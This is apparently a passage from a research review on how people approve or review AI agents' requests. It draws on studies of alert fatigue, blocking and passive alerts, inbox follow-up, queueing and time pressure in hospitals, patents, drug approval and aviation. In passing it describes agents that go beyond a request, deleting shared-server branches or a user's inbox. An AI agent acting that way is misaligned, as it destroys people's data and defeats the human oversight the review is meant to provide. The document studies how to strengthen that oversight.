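Browser warnings are also much rarer than permission prompts. Chrome installations with any malware warnings displayed about three in the month of the study, while some of Anthropic's testers answered 50 prompts in one session. The browser study shows that people can take rare, reliable warnings seriously, but it provides little evidence about how they respond to frequent ones.

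### Fewer alerts, or graded ones

If needless alerts make people miss important ones, removing them should improve the response to those that remain. A Baltimore hospital tried this in 2014. Its prescribing software had been warning about both "severe" and "intermediate" interactions between drugs, and the hospital turned off the intermediate warnings. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after. To tell which alert a doctor was responding to, the researchers looked separately at orders that triggered only one:

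| Type of alert | Before: accepted | After: accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but this could have happened without any doctor paying more attention. If doctors had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, the overall rate before the change would have been 2.1%, and removing the intermediate alerts would have raised it to 3.9%. The researchers acknowledge that they might have found no difference if they had been able to compare only severe alerts.

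The duplicate and allergy alerts are a better test, because the hospital didn't change them. If interaction alerts had worn doctors down too much to notice other alerts, doctors should have accepted more of these afterwards. They accepted the same share of duplicate alerts and a smaller share of allergy alerts. The reduction may have been too small to affect how doctors responded, since 16% of orders still triggered an alert, down from 26%. Having fewer interruptions may have been reason enough to reduce the alerts, but the study didn't measure harm to patients or show that doctors caught more dangerous prescriptions. Similarly, people in Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant did not block more overreach when they received fewer permission prompts.

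Another approach is to grade alerts so that serious ones stand out. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same source of interaction alerts, only one of which displayed them differently according to severity. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* reports that doctors at that hospital accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other.

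A rate of 100% is suspicious. Doctors nearly always have some good reasons to override an alert, so the software may not have let them. In that case, the figure would reflect a block rather than better attention. The two hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

Doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 drug interaction alerts marked "very severe", according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those, so most of the doctors' decisions were probably sound. But if that rate held for all the overrides, about 1,100 would have needed a correction. One combination of blood-thinning drugs produced almost half the alerts, so refining a single rule could have removed many of them.

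Training can help a little. After nurses in intensive care units received a manual on managing alarms, they responded effectively to 46.9% of alarms, up from 38.9%, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. An effective response meant checking the alarm and dealing with its cause, or telling a doctor. The rate of effective responses is closer to a measure of detection than an acceptance rate is.

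### Disbelief, habituation and tiredness

A person who misses a real alarm after many false ones may have stopped believing the alarm, stopped noticing it, or become tired. These causes can occur together, but they leave different traces and need different remedies:

| Cause | What one would expect to see | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Quick responses to alarms that are usually real, slow ones to the rest | Removing false alarms, or showing what makes this one different |
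| Habituation | Recovery when the alarm looks different, and partly after a break | Varying the appearance and showing it less often |
| Tiredness | Slower responses to everything late in a shift | Breaks, shorter shifts and less other work |

The nurses' behavior fits disbelief best, with perhaps a little tiredness. Someone who has stopped believing an alarm may not feel tired. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the alerts in their system were not effective, so staff didn't rely on them and "there's no fatigue involved there". A longer break would not improve this clinician's response to a real alert.

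Nurses can have good reason to doubt an alarm. In the 2017 study, there were 235 alarms for each one that needed action. If a nurse took two minutes to check every alarm, she would need nearly eight hours to find one child who needed her help, and her other patients would suffer.

But people can also discount alarms too much. Ancker and colleagues mention **probability matching**, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it proves worth responding to. Suppose one alarm in ten is real, and a person who can't tell which ones are real answers one in ten. She will catch only 10% of the real ones on average. If a 10% chance of an emergency is worth a visit, she should answer every alarm.

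Reading every request can be worth a developer's time even when very few are dangerous. If one request in 200 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read, she spends about 67 minutes reading for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile if she would recognize the danger and missing it would lose her a day's work, although it won't feel worthwhile while she is reading the 199 harmless requests.

The falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers could reflect any of the three causes. Randomly changing the prompt's colors might help testers who had stopped noticing it, but not those who had decided that prompts were always harmless. A distinctive prompt reserved for commands that delete shared data or send it elsewhere could help both groups, because it would signal a more dangerous command. It would have to stay rare, because if the software used it for every command that might delete something,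 developers would soon have as much reason to override it as the doctors had to override their "very severe" alerts.

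## Does it matter how the reviewer is notified?

How a request arrives strongly affects whether people respond, but they don't always respond correctly. In one hospital trial, a dialog that blocked a dangerous prescription made doctors about four times as likely to drop it, but it also delayed a needed drug for four patients. In a group of American clinics, abnormal scan results went to doctors' electronic inboxes without blocking their work, and about one in 13 got no follow-up within four weeks.

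### Seen, opened or acted on correctly

Software can put a request in front of a person in at least four ways. A dialog stops their work until they answer. A passive notice, such as a colored banner, appears on the screen but needs no answer. A push message appears on their phone. An inbox or dashboard holds a list that they go through when they choose. Each channel tends to come with its own measure of success:

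| Channel | Typical measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dialog | Whether the person went ahead or stopped | Whether stopping was right |
| Passive notice | Whether the person noticed it | Whether it changed their decision |
| Push message | How soon the person got it or answered | Whether they read it before answering |
| Inbox or dashboard | Whether the person opened the item | Whether they did anything about it |

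Tasse, Ankolekar and Hailpern (2016), in *Getting Users’ Attention in Web Apps in Likable, Minimally Annoying Ways*, had 1,505 people play a card game for five minutes. Halfway through, nearly all the players saw one of 15 kinds of notice, ranging from a pop-up that blocked the page to a small number on a message icon. The researchers measured how noticeable, annoying and likable people found each notice, and whether they remembered a picture in it. They suggest using glowing shadows and numbered icons. But the players had nothing to approve or refuse, and none saw more than one notice, so the experiment can't show which kind reviewers would still read after seeing it many times.

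Anthropic, Yan, and Hossain and colleagues all used on-screen prompts in their experiments on agent approvals, so none compared the four channels directly. A fair test would send the same agent requests through each channel and count the harmful actions people stopped and the useful ones they delayed. Without such a test, most of the evidence comes from hospitals and older security software.

### A prescription that the software would not process

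Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At two Philadelphia hospitals, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a way to stop doctors from prescribing the drugs together. They randomly divided 1,981 clinicians, mostly doctors in training, into two groups.

According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, when someone in the first group ordered the combination, a window appeared with a message that the software could not process the order. The clinician could get past it by entering that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection, or by phoning the pharmacist. In the second group, the hospitals kept their existing system, in which a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered both drugs.

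Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, calls the window a "nearly hard stop". In its terms, a hard stop blocks the order and a soft stop only issues a warning. TechTarget describes a Yale team's broader definition, which also counts an alert as a hard stop if a third party can override it.

| | Blocking window | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analyzed | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
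| Clinician reordered it | 83 | 128 |

At the second group's rate, the first group would have dropped about 26 orders, so the window stopped roughly 85 additional orders. But two patients received the antibiotic late and two received warfarin late. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. None of the four patients came to harm, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after six of its planned seven months.

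That is one known delay for about every 21 additional orders stopped. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many of those orders would have caused serious bleeding, which the 57.2% doesn't measure. The researchers also counted every dropped order as the desired response, even if the patient needed both drugs, so the 57.2% isn't a catch rate. Strom says about 300 patients a year at the hospitals receive the combination, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

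The ten-minute limit may also have favored the window. If a pharmacist took 15 minutes to call and the doctor then canceled the order, that would still have counted as a failure. The two groups may have differed less in what patients eventually took than the results suggest.

The delays suggest how to design a better block. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reports that some patients who needed antibiotics as treatment got them late, and that clinicians inadvertently stopped warfarin. The window's on-screen exception covered only preventing one infection, so a doctor who wanted to treat an infection had to phone. A broader exception might have avoided the antibiotic delays, and a reminder to restart warfarin might have avoided the warfarin delays.

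The ethics board at first objected to the trial because it thought the window would so obviously help that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical. It let the trial go ahead on condition that someone monitored patients for harm, and without that monitoring the trial might have looked like a complete success.

Blocking approval for agents could cause similar problems. If an agent needs permission to restart a failed payment system, every minute spent waiting for approval prolongs the outage. Yan and Hossain and colleagues counted the useful actions that people refused, but a refusal in a simulation harms nobody. A company that introduces blocking approval would have to track the harm from delays and refusals itself.

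### Do interruptions work better than passive notices?

Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of computer alerts that appear when clinicians prescribe drugs. They separated interruptive alerts, which require a response, from passive ones, which don't:

| Type of study | Interruptive alerts: studies that found better prescribing | Passive alerts: studies that found better prescribing |
|---|---|---|
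| Randomized trials | 8 of 12 | no trials |
| Before-and-after and time-series studies | 38 of 43 | 4 of 4 |

The trial by Strom and colleagues is one of the eight successes, which shows how little "better prescribing" can tell us about harm to patients. The perfect record of passive alerts is also weak evidence, because there would be a 61% chance of four successes out of four if they succeeded as often as interruptive alerts did in the same kind of study. Without random assignment, researchers can also credit an alert with a change that would have happened anyway, and they are more likely to publish good results than bad ones.

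Still, one of the four passive systems was linked to less kidney damage among patients, an outcome that matters more than a change in prescriptions. Bell and colleagues suggest that doctors already knew it was important to adjust doses for patients with kidney problems. A passive notice may be enough when the reader wants the information. Bell and colleagues expect interruptive alerts to work better in general, but no trial in their review compared the two, so they base this on design principles and the lack of passive trials.

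In Li and colleagues' experiment with compromised agents, 20% of participants who saw a small warning beside every reply reported something unusual, compared with 25% of those who got an interrupting alert when the agent's output was suspicious. With 60 people in each group, that is 12 people against 15, which could easily be chance. (Elsewhere the paper gives the group size as about 100, but the gap would be inconclusive at that size too.) Both warnings did better than a single notice at the start.

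The interruption seemed to help most when people could easily check the agent's work:

| Task | Noticed something unusual with a notice at the start | Noticed something unusual with an interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choosing transport for a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

A person can spot a strange sentence in a cover letter by reading it, but has to look up fares to discover that an agent has inflated a price. However, the tasks also involved different attacks, and only about 20 people did each task with the interrupting alert, so 15% is three people. This kind of alert depends on software having already detected a possible problem.

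### Making people read the part that matters

People don't always read what interrupts them. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested dialogs that directed people to the one field they needed to read.

In the first experiment, 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing online games reached a site that seemed to require Microsoft software. An installation dialog named the publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". With a plain dialog, 61% of people who saw the misspelled name installed the software, compared with 63% of those who saw the real one, so the misspelling made almost no difference.

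Other versions displayed the publisher's name in yellow on black, disabled the install button for five seconds while a highlight moved to the name, or made people retype it. A later experiment tested similar dialogs on people who had already dismissed them many times:

| Dialog | Installed from the fake publisher | Installed from the real publisher | Noticed a change at once after many repetitions |
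|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61% | 63% | 14% |
| Yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 15% |
| Moving highlight and delay | 31% | 60% | 59% |
| Retyping | 32% | 60% | 73% |

In the first experiment, all three special dialogs helped people tell the fake publisher from the real one. Sensitivity (d′) was 0.07 with the plain dialog and about 0.7 with the others, counting a refusal of the fake as a catch and a refusal of the real one as a false alarm. Colored text did nearly as well as retyping and took far less effort.

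Repetition removed the benefit of color. In the later experiment, 872 people spent up to five minutes dismissing dialogs as fast as they could. For the first half, the key field contained only a running count, and then it changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early. With the plain dialog, 14% noticed the change at once, a result Vance and colleagues cited as evidence of habituation. People who used the slower dialogs noticed it more often. They also saw fewer dialogs, but this doesn't explain the difference, because only 13% of people noticed the change after just 22 plain dialogs.

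Nobody in this experiment faced a security risk. People given a slow dialog also had more reason to try the "No" button, so the experiment may exaggerate the benefit of slowing them down.

In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues added groups that had seen the dialog only a few times, to measure how much repetition reduced attention. With the plain dialog, repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change by two thirds. The share also fell with some of the dialogs that imposed a delay, but not with the two that made people interact with the changing text. Making people wait therefore seems less reliable than making them interact with the words they need to read.

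Retyping also leads people to refuse harmless requests, though. In another of the 2013 experiments, a game requested access either to a harmless website cookie or to every file on the computer. With the plain dialog, 51% of people granted the dangerous request and 57% granted the harmless one. With the retyping dialog, approvals fell to 7% and 23%, respectively. Many people apparently decided that the game wasn't worth the typing. Fewer than 60 people used the retyping dialog, so these figures are rough. Doubling a five-second delay also reduced harmless approvals about as much as dangerous ones.

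If an agent asked to delete branches from a shared server, the equivalent would be making the developer type the branch names, so that she has to look at what the command covers. This would be tiresome for routine requests. Even dragging the mouse across the key text, one of the faster methods, added three or four seconds after practice, which is five to seven minutes over 100 requests. Such a step also works only if the danger is visible. A developer who retyped `make clean && make` would not learn what a hidden file makes the command delete. None of the agent experiments included a step like this, so its effect on agent approvals is unknown.

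### Requests on a phone

A push message can reach someone away from their desk, so it should reduce approval latency. Some hospitals text dangerous laboratory results to doctors for this reason. A faster message helps only if the doctor then makes the right decision. *Comparison of warfarin therapy clinical outcomes*, which evaluates one such system, notes that the effects of computerized reminders on doctors' performance and patients' health are not well studied.

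Repeated push requests have led people to approve sign-ins they didn't start. The usual remedy is to make them type a number shown on the sign-in screen. Someone who isn't signing in doesn't have the number, so they can't approve the request by reflex.

Copying this directly would be less useful for agents. If the number appeared in the developer's coding session, typing it would prove that she had the session in front of her, but not that she had read the command. Typing the name of the database to be deleted would be a better check.

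A phone also has less room for evidence. The full history that helped volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues would be hard to fit on one, so a developer may answer sooner but with less information. If the phone can't show what she needs, it may be better to let her pause the agent from there and decide at her desk. Being able to pause would have helped the user in Willison's story, who couldn't stop her agent from her phone as it deleted her inbox.

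### Abnormal scans in an inbox

People can choose when to deal with a request in an inbox, and they may never get to it. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) tracked 1,196 alerts about seriously abnormal scans and X-rays at a Houston veterans' hospital and its clinics. The alerts appeared in a window whenever a clinician logged on or switched between patients' records, but the clinician could ignore it.

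After two weeks, the researchers checked whether anyone had opened each alert. After four weeks, they looked for a response, such as a further test or a call to the patient. If they found none in the records, they phoned the clinician to ask.

| | Follow-up within four weeks | No timely follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone opened the alert | 908 | 71 | 979 |
| Nobody opened it | 196 | 21 | 217 |
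| Total | 1,104 | 92 | 1,196 |

Nobody opened 18.1% of the alerts, and 7.7% got no timely follow-up. These were largely different alerts, since someone had opened 71 of the 92 that got no timely follow-up. Clinicians did not follow up in time on 7.3% of the opened alerts and 9.7% of the unopened ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They dealt with most of the unopened alerts anyway, sometimes because they had come across the report during a visit or heard from the radiologist.

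The inbox's design may have contributed. Opening an alert removed it from the window, so a doctor who meant to deal with it later lost the reminder. Unopened alerts disappeared after two weeks. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping each alert on the screen until a clinician signs a statement of what they have done. An inbox for agent actions could likewise clear an item only when the reviewer records a decision.

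Of the 92 missed results, 26 led to a new diagnosis, including 11 cancers. After the researchers phoned about the missed results, clinicians took appropriate action on half of them within about a week.

Timely follow-up was also more common when a radiologist spoke to a clinician as well as sending the alert. Only 3 of 206 such results lacked timely follow-up, compared with 84 of 745 when the alert was the only communication. These counts exclude patients admitted to the hospital soon afterwards. But radiologists probably called mainly about emergencies, which doctors would have treated quickly anyway.

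### When two people get the same alert

If someone other than the patient's regular doctor ordered a scan, the software alerted both of them so that either could act if the other missed the alert.

| | One recipient | Two recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 589 | 607 |
| Nobody opened the alert | 12.0% | 24.0% |
| No timely follow-up | 6.6% | 8.7% |

If two recipients each independently failed to open 12% of alerts, only 1.4% of alerts would go unopened by both. By the same reasoning, only 0.4% of results should have gone without timely follow-up, but both actual figures were far higher.

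The evidence that a second recipient made follow-up worse is weaker. The difference between 6.6% and 8.7% could be chance. After adjusting for other factors, Singh and colleagues estimated that the odds of missing follow-up were about twice as high with two recipients, but the 95% interval ran from barely higher to about three and a half times as high.

Singh and colleagues suspect that each clinician assumed the other would act. Seven of the clinicians they phoned volunteered that follow-up was someone else's job. But alerts with two recipients also arose in more complicated circumstances. Some involved trainees, who worked in the clinics at most one day every two weeks and left 49% of their alerts unopened. The adjustment may not have fully accounted for these differences.

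A company might similarly send an agent's request to a channel with five engineers, expecting at least one to read it carefully. With blocking approval, if all five leave it to someone else, the action waits, and someone may eventually complain about the delay. With asynchronous review, the action has already happened, and the engineers may never learn that nobody checked it. Singh and colleagues recommend a clear policy on who is responsible for each abnormal result. A company could do the same for agents by assigning each request to one named engineer, with a second who takes over only when the first is away.

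## What do backlogs and deadlines do to the quality of decisions?

When work piles up or a deadline gets close, reviewers can keep up by spending less time on each decision. The best evidence that this lowers quality comes from American patent examiners, who grant more patents when they have less time, including some they probably should have refused. Researchers have argued since 2008 about whether deadlines have a similar effect on drug approvals. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether waiting does harm by itself.

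### How a queue grows

Suppose a reviewer can decide 20 requests an hour, or one every three minutes on average. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time between a request and the decision is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour and μ is the number she can decide per hour. W is the average approval latency in hours, and it includes the three minutes she spends on the decision.

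| Requests per hour | Average approval latency | Average number of undecided requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 min | 1 |
| 18 | 30 min | 9 |
| 19 | 60 min | 19 |
| 20 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 18 to 19 requests an hour adds less than 6% to the reviewer's work but doubles the average latency. Requests arrive irregularly, so sometimes she has nothing to do and sometimes she gets several at once. She can't use a quiet spell to decide requests that haven't arrived yet, and at 19 an hour she has only 5% of her time left for catching up. Some requests wait much longer than average, with about one in seven waiting more than two hours for a decision at that rate.

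Breaks also create long-lasting backlogs. If 18 requests an hour keep arriving during a one-hour meeting, the reviewer comes back to 18 extra requests. She can decide only two more an hour than arrive, so she needs about nine hours to catch up.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that one reviewer works without breaks, and that decision times follow an exponential distribution, with many short decisions and a few very long ones. If every decision took exactly three minutes, the average latency at 19 requests an hour would be about 32 minutes instead of 60. If agents sent their requests in bursts, it would be longer than 60 minutes.

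Blocking approval also limits the length of the queue, because an agent that has stopped to wait for an answer can't make another request. Five agents that each make one request at a time can never have more than five requests waiting, though all five agents may be idle. Under asynchronous review, agents keep working while they wait, so the queue can keep growing.

The least realistic assumption is that the reviewer works at the same speed however long the queue gets. At 19 requests an hour, cutting her average decision time from 3 minutes to 2.5 would reduce the average latency from 60 minutes to 12, which gives her a strong incentive to hurry. But she may have been using those 30 seconds to work out which files a command would delete, in which case her catch rate falls even as latency improves.

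It is safer to reduce latency without making reviewers read faster. Removing 4 harmless requests an hour would also bring it down to 12 minutes, and adding a second reviewer to share the queue would bring it down to about 4 minutes.

### Patent examiners with less time per application

Patent examiners in the United States spend an average of 19 hours on each application, reading it, searching for earlier patents and publications that contain the same idea, and deciding whether the invention deserves a patent. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the time allotted per application by roughly 10% to 15%, and the Patent Office checks every two weeks whether examiners are meeting their quotas.

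*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) used these promotions to measure the effect of having less time. It followed the same examiners through their careers rather than just comparing senior examiners with junior ones, who have less experience and may differ in other ways. The data covered more than a million applications that the office finished with between 2002 and 2012.

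Several features of the system helped them isolate the effect of time:

- Examiners reached these promotions after different numbers of years, so the researchers could separate the effect of a promotion from that of experience.
- Some promotions and pay raises left the time per application unchanged, which helped to separate the effect of time from that of pay and status.
- Supervisors generally assigned applications at random within a technology group, so promoted examiners were probably not getting better inventions.

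With less time, examiners searched less for earlier work and issued fewer rejections for obviousness. These rejections take especially long because an examiner often has to piece together several publications to show that an invention is obvious. Examiners also granted more patents. Between grades 7 and 14, the time allowed falls by about half, and Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the grant rate rises by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, from a base of about two thirds.

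A higher grant rate isn't necessarily worse, since examiners with more time might have been too strict. So the researchers checked whether the same inventions also received patents in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar rules but put more resources into each application. After a promotion cut an examiner's time, the inventions she approved were less likely to receive patents there. Some of the extra patents were probably mistakes, but nobody counted the bad applications, so there is no way to calculate a catch rate from the study.

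Patent examiners who ran short of time erred toward approval because the law requires them to grant an application unless they can explain why it fails. If applicants had to prove that they deserved a patent, the same time pressure might produce needless refusals instead.

With blocking approval, the default is reversed, because an unanswered request stays blocked. But approving usually takes one click, whereas refusing stops the agent and may leave the developer to find another way to do the task, so time pressure would probably push her toward approval as well. This is a guess, because the experiments by Anthropic, Yan, and Hossain and colleagues did not vary how much time people had.

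### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs before companies can sell them. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the reviews, and the FDA aims to decide 90% of applications on time. The deadline for ordinary drugs was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. The deadline for priority drugs, which treat serious conditions or offer a significant improvement, is six months.

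These deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, analyzed 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four, and nearly twelve times as likely as in month eight. Before the deadline existed, approval was less likely in month six than in either month four or month eight.

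It is much less clear whether the approvals just before a deadline were worse. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in March 2008 that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline, and 3% of other drugs, were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a boxed warning, the most serious kind of warning on a drug's label. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" itself.

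The corrected percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs near a deadline and 11 at other times, so a few warnings can change them a lot. If five of those 13 had belonged to the other group, the rates would have been 10% and 7%.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of receiving a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with other drugs. These estimates adjust for the disease, the year, the company's experience, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and whether the drug had priority review.

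Three economists, Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, then reanalyzed the question in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli worked at the FDA and had written the agency's reply in 2008. They argue that the 2012 study contains clear data errors and leaves out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and added other factors, the link with deadlines was neither robust nor statistically significant. Each side had its own work to defend, so the FDA's involvement and Carpenter's persistence are both weak evidence of who is right.

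One possible missing factor is whether a drug already had a boxed warning when the FDA approved it. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), a study by FDA officials Schick, Miller and colleagues, found that such drugs were nearly four times as likely to get further boxed warnings later, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Priority review also predicted later problems, but other easily measured information from the review generally did not. Some dangers appear only after many people have taken a drug, and the researchers suspect that reviewers could not have foreseen many of the later problems from the data they had.

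A separate group, Nicholas Downing and colleagues, again found a link in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), which followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. The 123 safety events they found were 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 public safety communications (Brennan, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, 2017). Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of events of other drugs (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05). Many of these drugs were probably also in Carpenter's data, so the evidence is only partly new, but the broader definition of a safety event makes the result less dependent on a few warnings.

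### Harder drugs or hastier reviews

Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events. This is probably because the FDA could approve them quickly when the evidence was clear, not because quick reviews made them safer.

In this way, selection could create the link between deadlines and later problems. If reviewers finish the easy drugs early, the drugs left near the deadline will be harder to judge and may cause more problems even if nobody rushes. But drugs that miss the deadline are presumably harder still, and they are in the comparison group. Selection would therefore exaggerate the effect of deadlines if most of the comparison drugs got early approval, and could hide some of it if most were late.

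Carpenter and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs that took a similar time before deadlines existed. They got similar results. If harder drugs take longer, that should have been true in both periods. However, the 1992 law also changed other things about drug review, and the drugs themselves changed.

Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This is some evidence that deadlines didn't do a lot of harm, but the fees also paid for more reviewers. The FDA's drug review center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so better staffing could have offset some rushed decisions.

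A reviewer may also have little reason to think that rushing is harmful, because any harm can take years to appear, while a missed deadline is obvious the next day. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports that the first safety event typically came 4.2 years after approval.

### A surge every December

Approvals also rise before dates that are not official deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals from the United States, Europe and Asia and found that 18.6% came in December, compared with about 8% if they were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea.

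Cohen and colleagues think this happens because regulators want to finish pending work before a break. Official targets don't explain it, because drug agencies count days from each application and the FDA reports its yearly output for a year that ends in September.

Drugs approved in December had more reports of side effects than those approved in other months, even among drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The difference was about 23% in the United States (95% interval 0% to about 50%) and 18% in Europe (6% to 32%). It was larger in years when an unusually large share of approvals came in December.

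Selection is harder to blame here, because Cohen and colleagues tested several versions of it:

| Possible explanation | What they found |
|---|---|
| Regulators save difficult drugs for December | December drugs were no more novel and had not spent longer under review |
| Companies time risky applications for a busy month | Drugs due for a decision in December had no more side effects than others |
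| December drugs are more popular, so more people report problems | The increase remained after adjustment for use of the drugs in the United States |

Drugs approved in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving had more reported side effects. Drugs approved in Europe that same week did not, and neither did drugs approved in either place in the week before Lunar New Year. Rushed review is a more plausible explanation than drugs being naturally riskier just before a country's own holiday, though the drugs could still differ in ways nobody measured.

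Cohen and colleagues also estimate that rushed approvals cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. For the lower figure, they assume 77 drugs approved each December, with about 1,200 adverse event reports per drug. A 20% increase adds about 18,500 reports, and 7.6% of reports involve a death. This assumes that haste caused every extra reported death, although a report records only a suspicion that the drug was responsible. It also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

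As with patents, the rush led to approvals. The researchers point out that people judge drug agencies by how many drugs they approve, and that nobody sees the injuries a rejection prevented. One of their proposals is to hold drugs approved during a rush until they get a second look in early January. A company could similarly recheck agent actions approved just before a holiday, if those actions haven't run yet or can still be undone.

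### When pilots had to give consent

Pilots have worked for decades with automation that can propose an action but cannot carry it out until they agree. Aviation researchers call this **management by consent**, and it is close to blocking approval for an AI agent.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to object or step in. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), their earlier paper from the same research, distinguishes two types of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, for example because it tells the pilot to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does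 more than the pilot expects, less, or something different.

Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. A pilot who expects an altitude change will check the altitude, but may have no reason to check whether anything else has changed.

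The same thing can happen when a user asks an agent to clean up old branches and it also deletes the ones on the shared server. The user checks that the action includes what she asked for, but the extra deletions are harder to notice when she is in a hurry. A useful permission prompt would therefore point out anything the action does beyond the request, although the software can only do this reliably if it knows what the user meant.

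Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots were worse at detecting conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. The second result is odd, since one would expect distrustful pilots to check more carefully. Warning developers not to trust their agents may not be enough to make them better reviewers.

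Time pressure can also make people less willing to review at all. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most respondents strongly preferred automation that needs their consent, but their preferences shifted toward automation that starts actions by itself when time was short, the workload was heavy or the task was less critical. Developers who switch off permission prompts during a busy week may be making a similar choice.

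The pilots were under a different kind of time pressure from developers, because an aircraft keeps descending while the pilot thinks, whereas an agent under blocking approval waits. The pressure on a developer comes from her other work and the requests still in the queue, and a company can reduce both. No one has repeated the experiment on pilots with developers approving agents' requests.

### Does waiting itself make reviewers miss more?

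Requests usually wait a long time because the reviewer is busy, so long approval latency and hurried decisions tend to occur together. If the reviewer misses more problems in requests that waited longer, the cause could be the wait or the hurry.

In patent examination, the effects of waiting and haste can be partly separated. An applicant may wait several years for a final decision, but the examiner spends only 19 hours on the application. The promotions that Frakes and Wasserman studied cut those hours, and examiners became less thorough, so a long wait evidently didn't make up for a short examination. The drugs approved in December had not been under review for longer than others, so waiting can't easily explain their extra side effects. Both cases suggest that haste makes decisions worse, but they don't rule out that waiting does too.

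Waiting could make decisions worse because reviewers forget context. A developer who remembers at 10:00 that she told her agent to leave the shared server alone may have forgotten by 10:40, after a meeting about something else. People who return to an interrupted task generally need time to find their place, and they sometimes repeat or skip a step. Reviewers may have less trouble, because they can often find what they need on the screen, while someone resuming her own task has to remember where she was.

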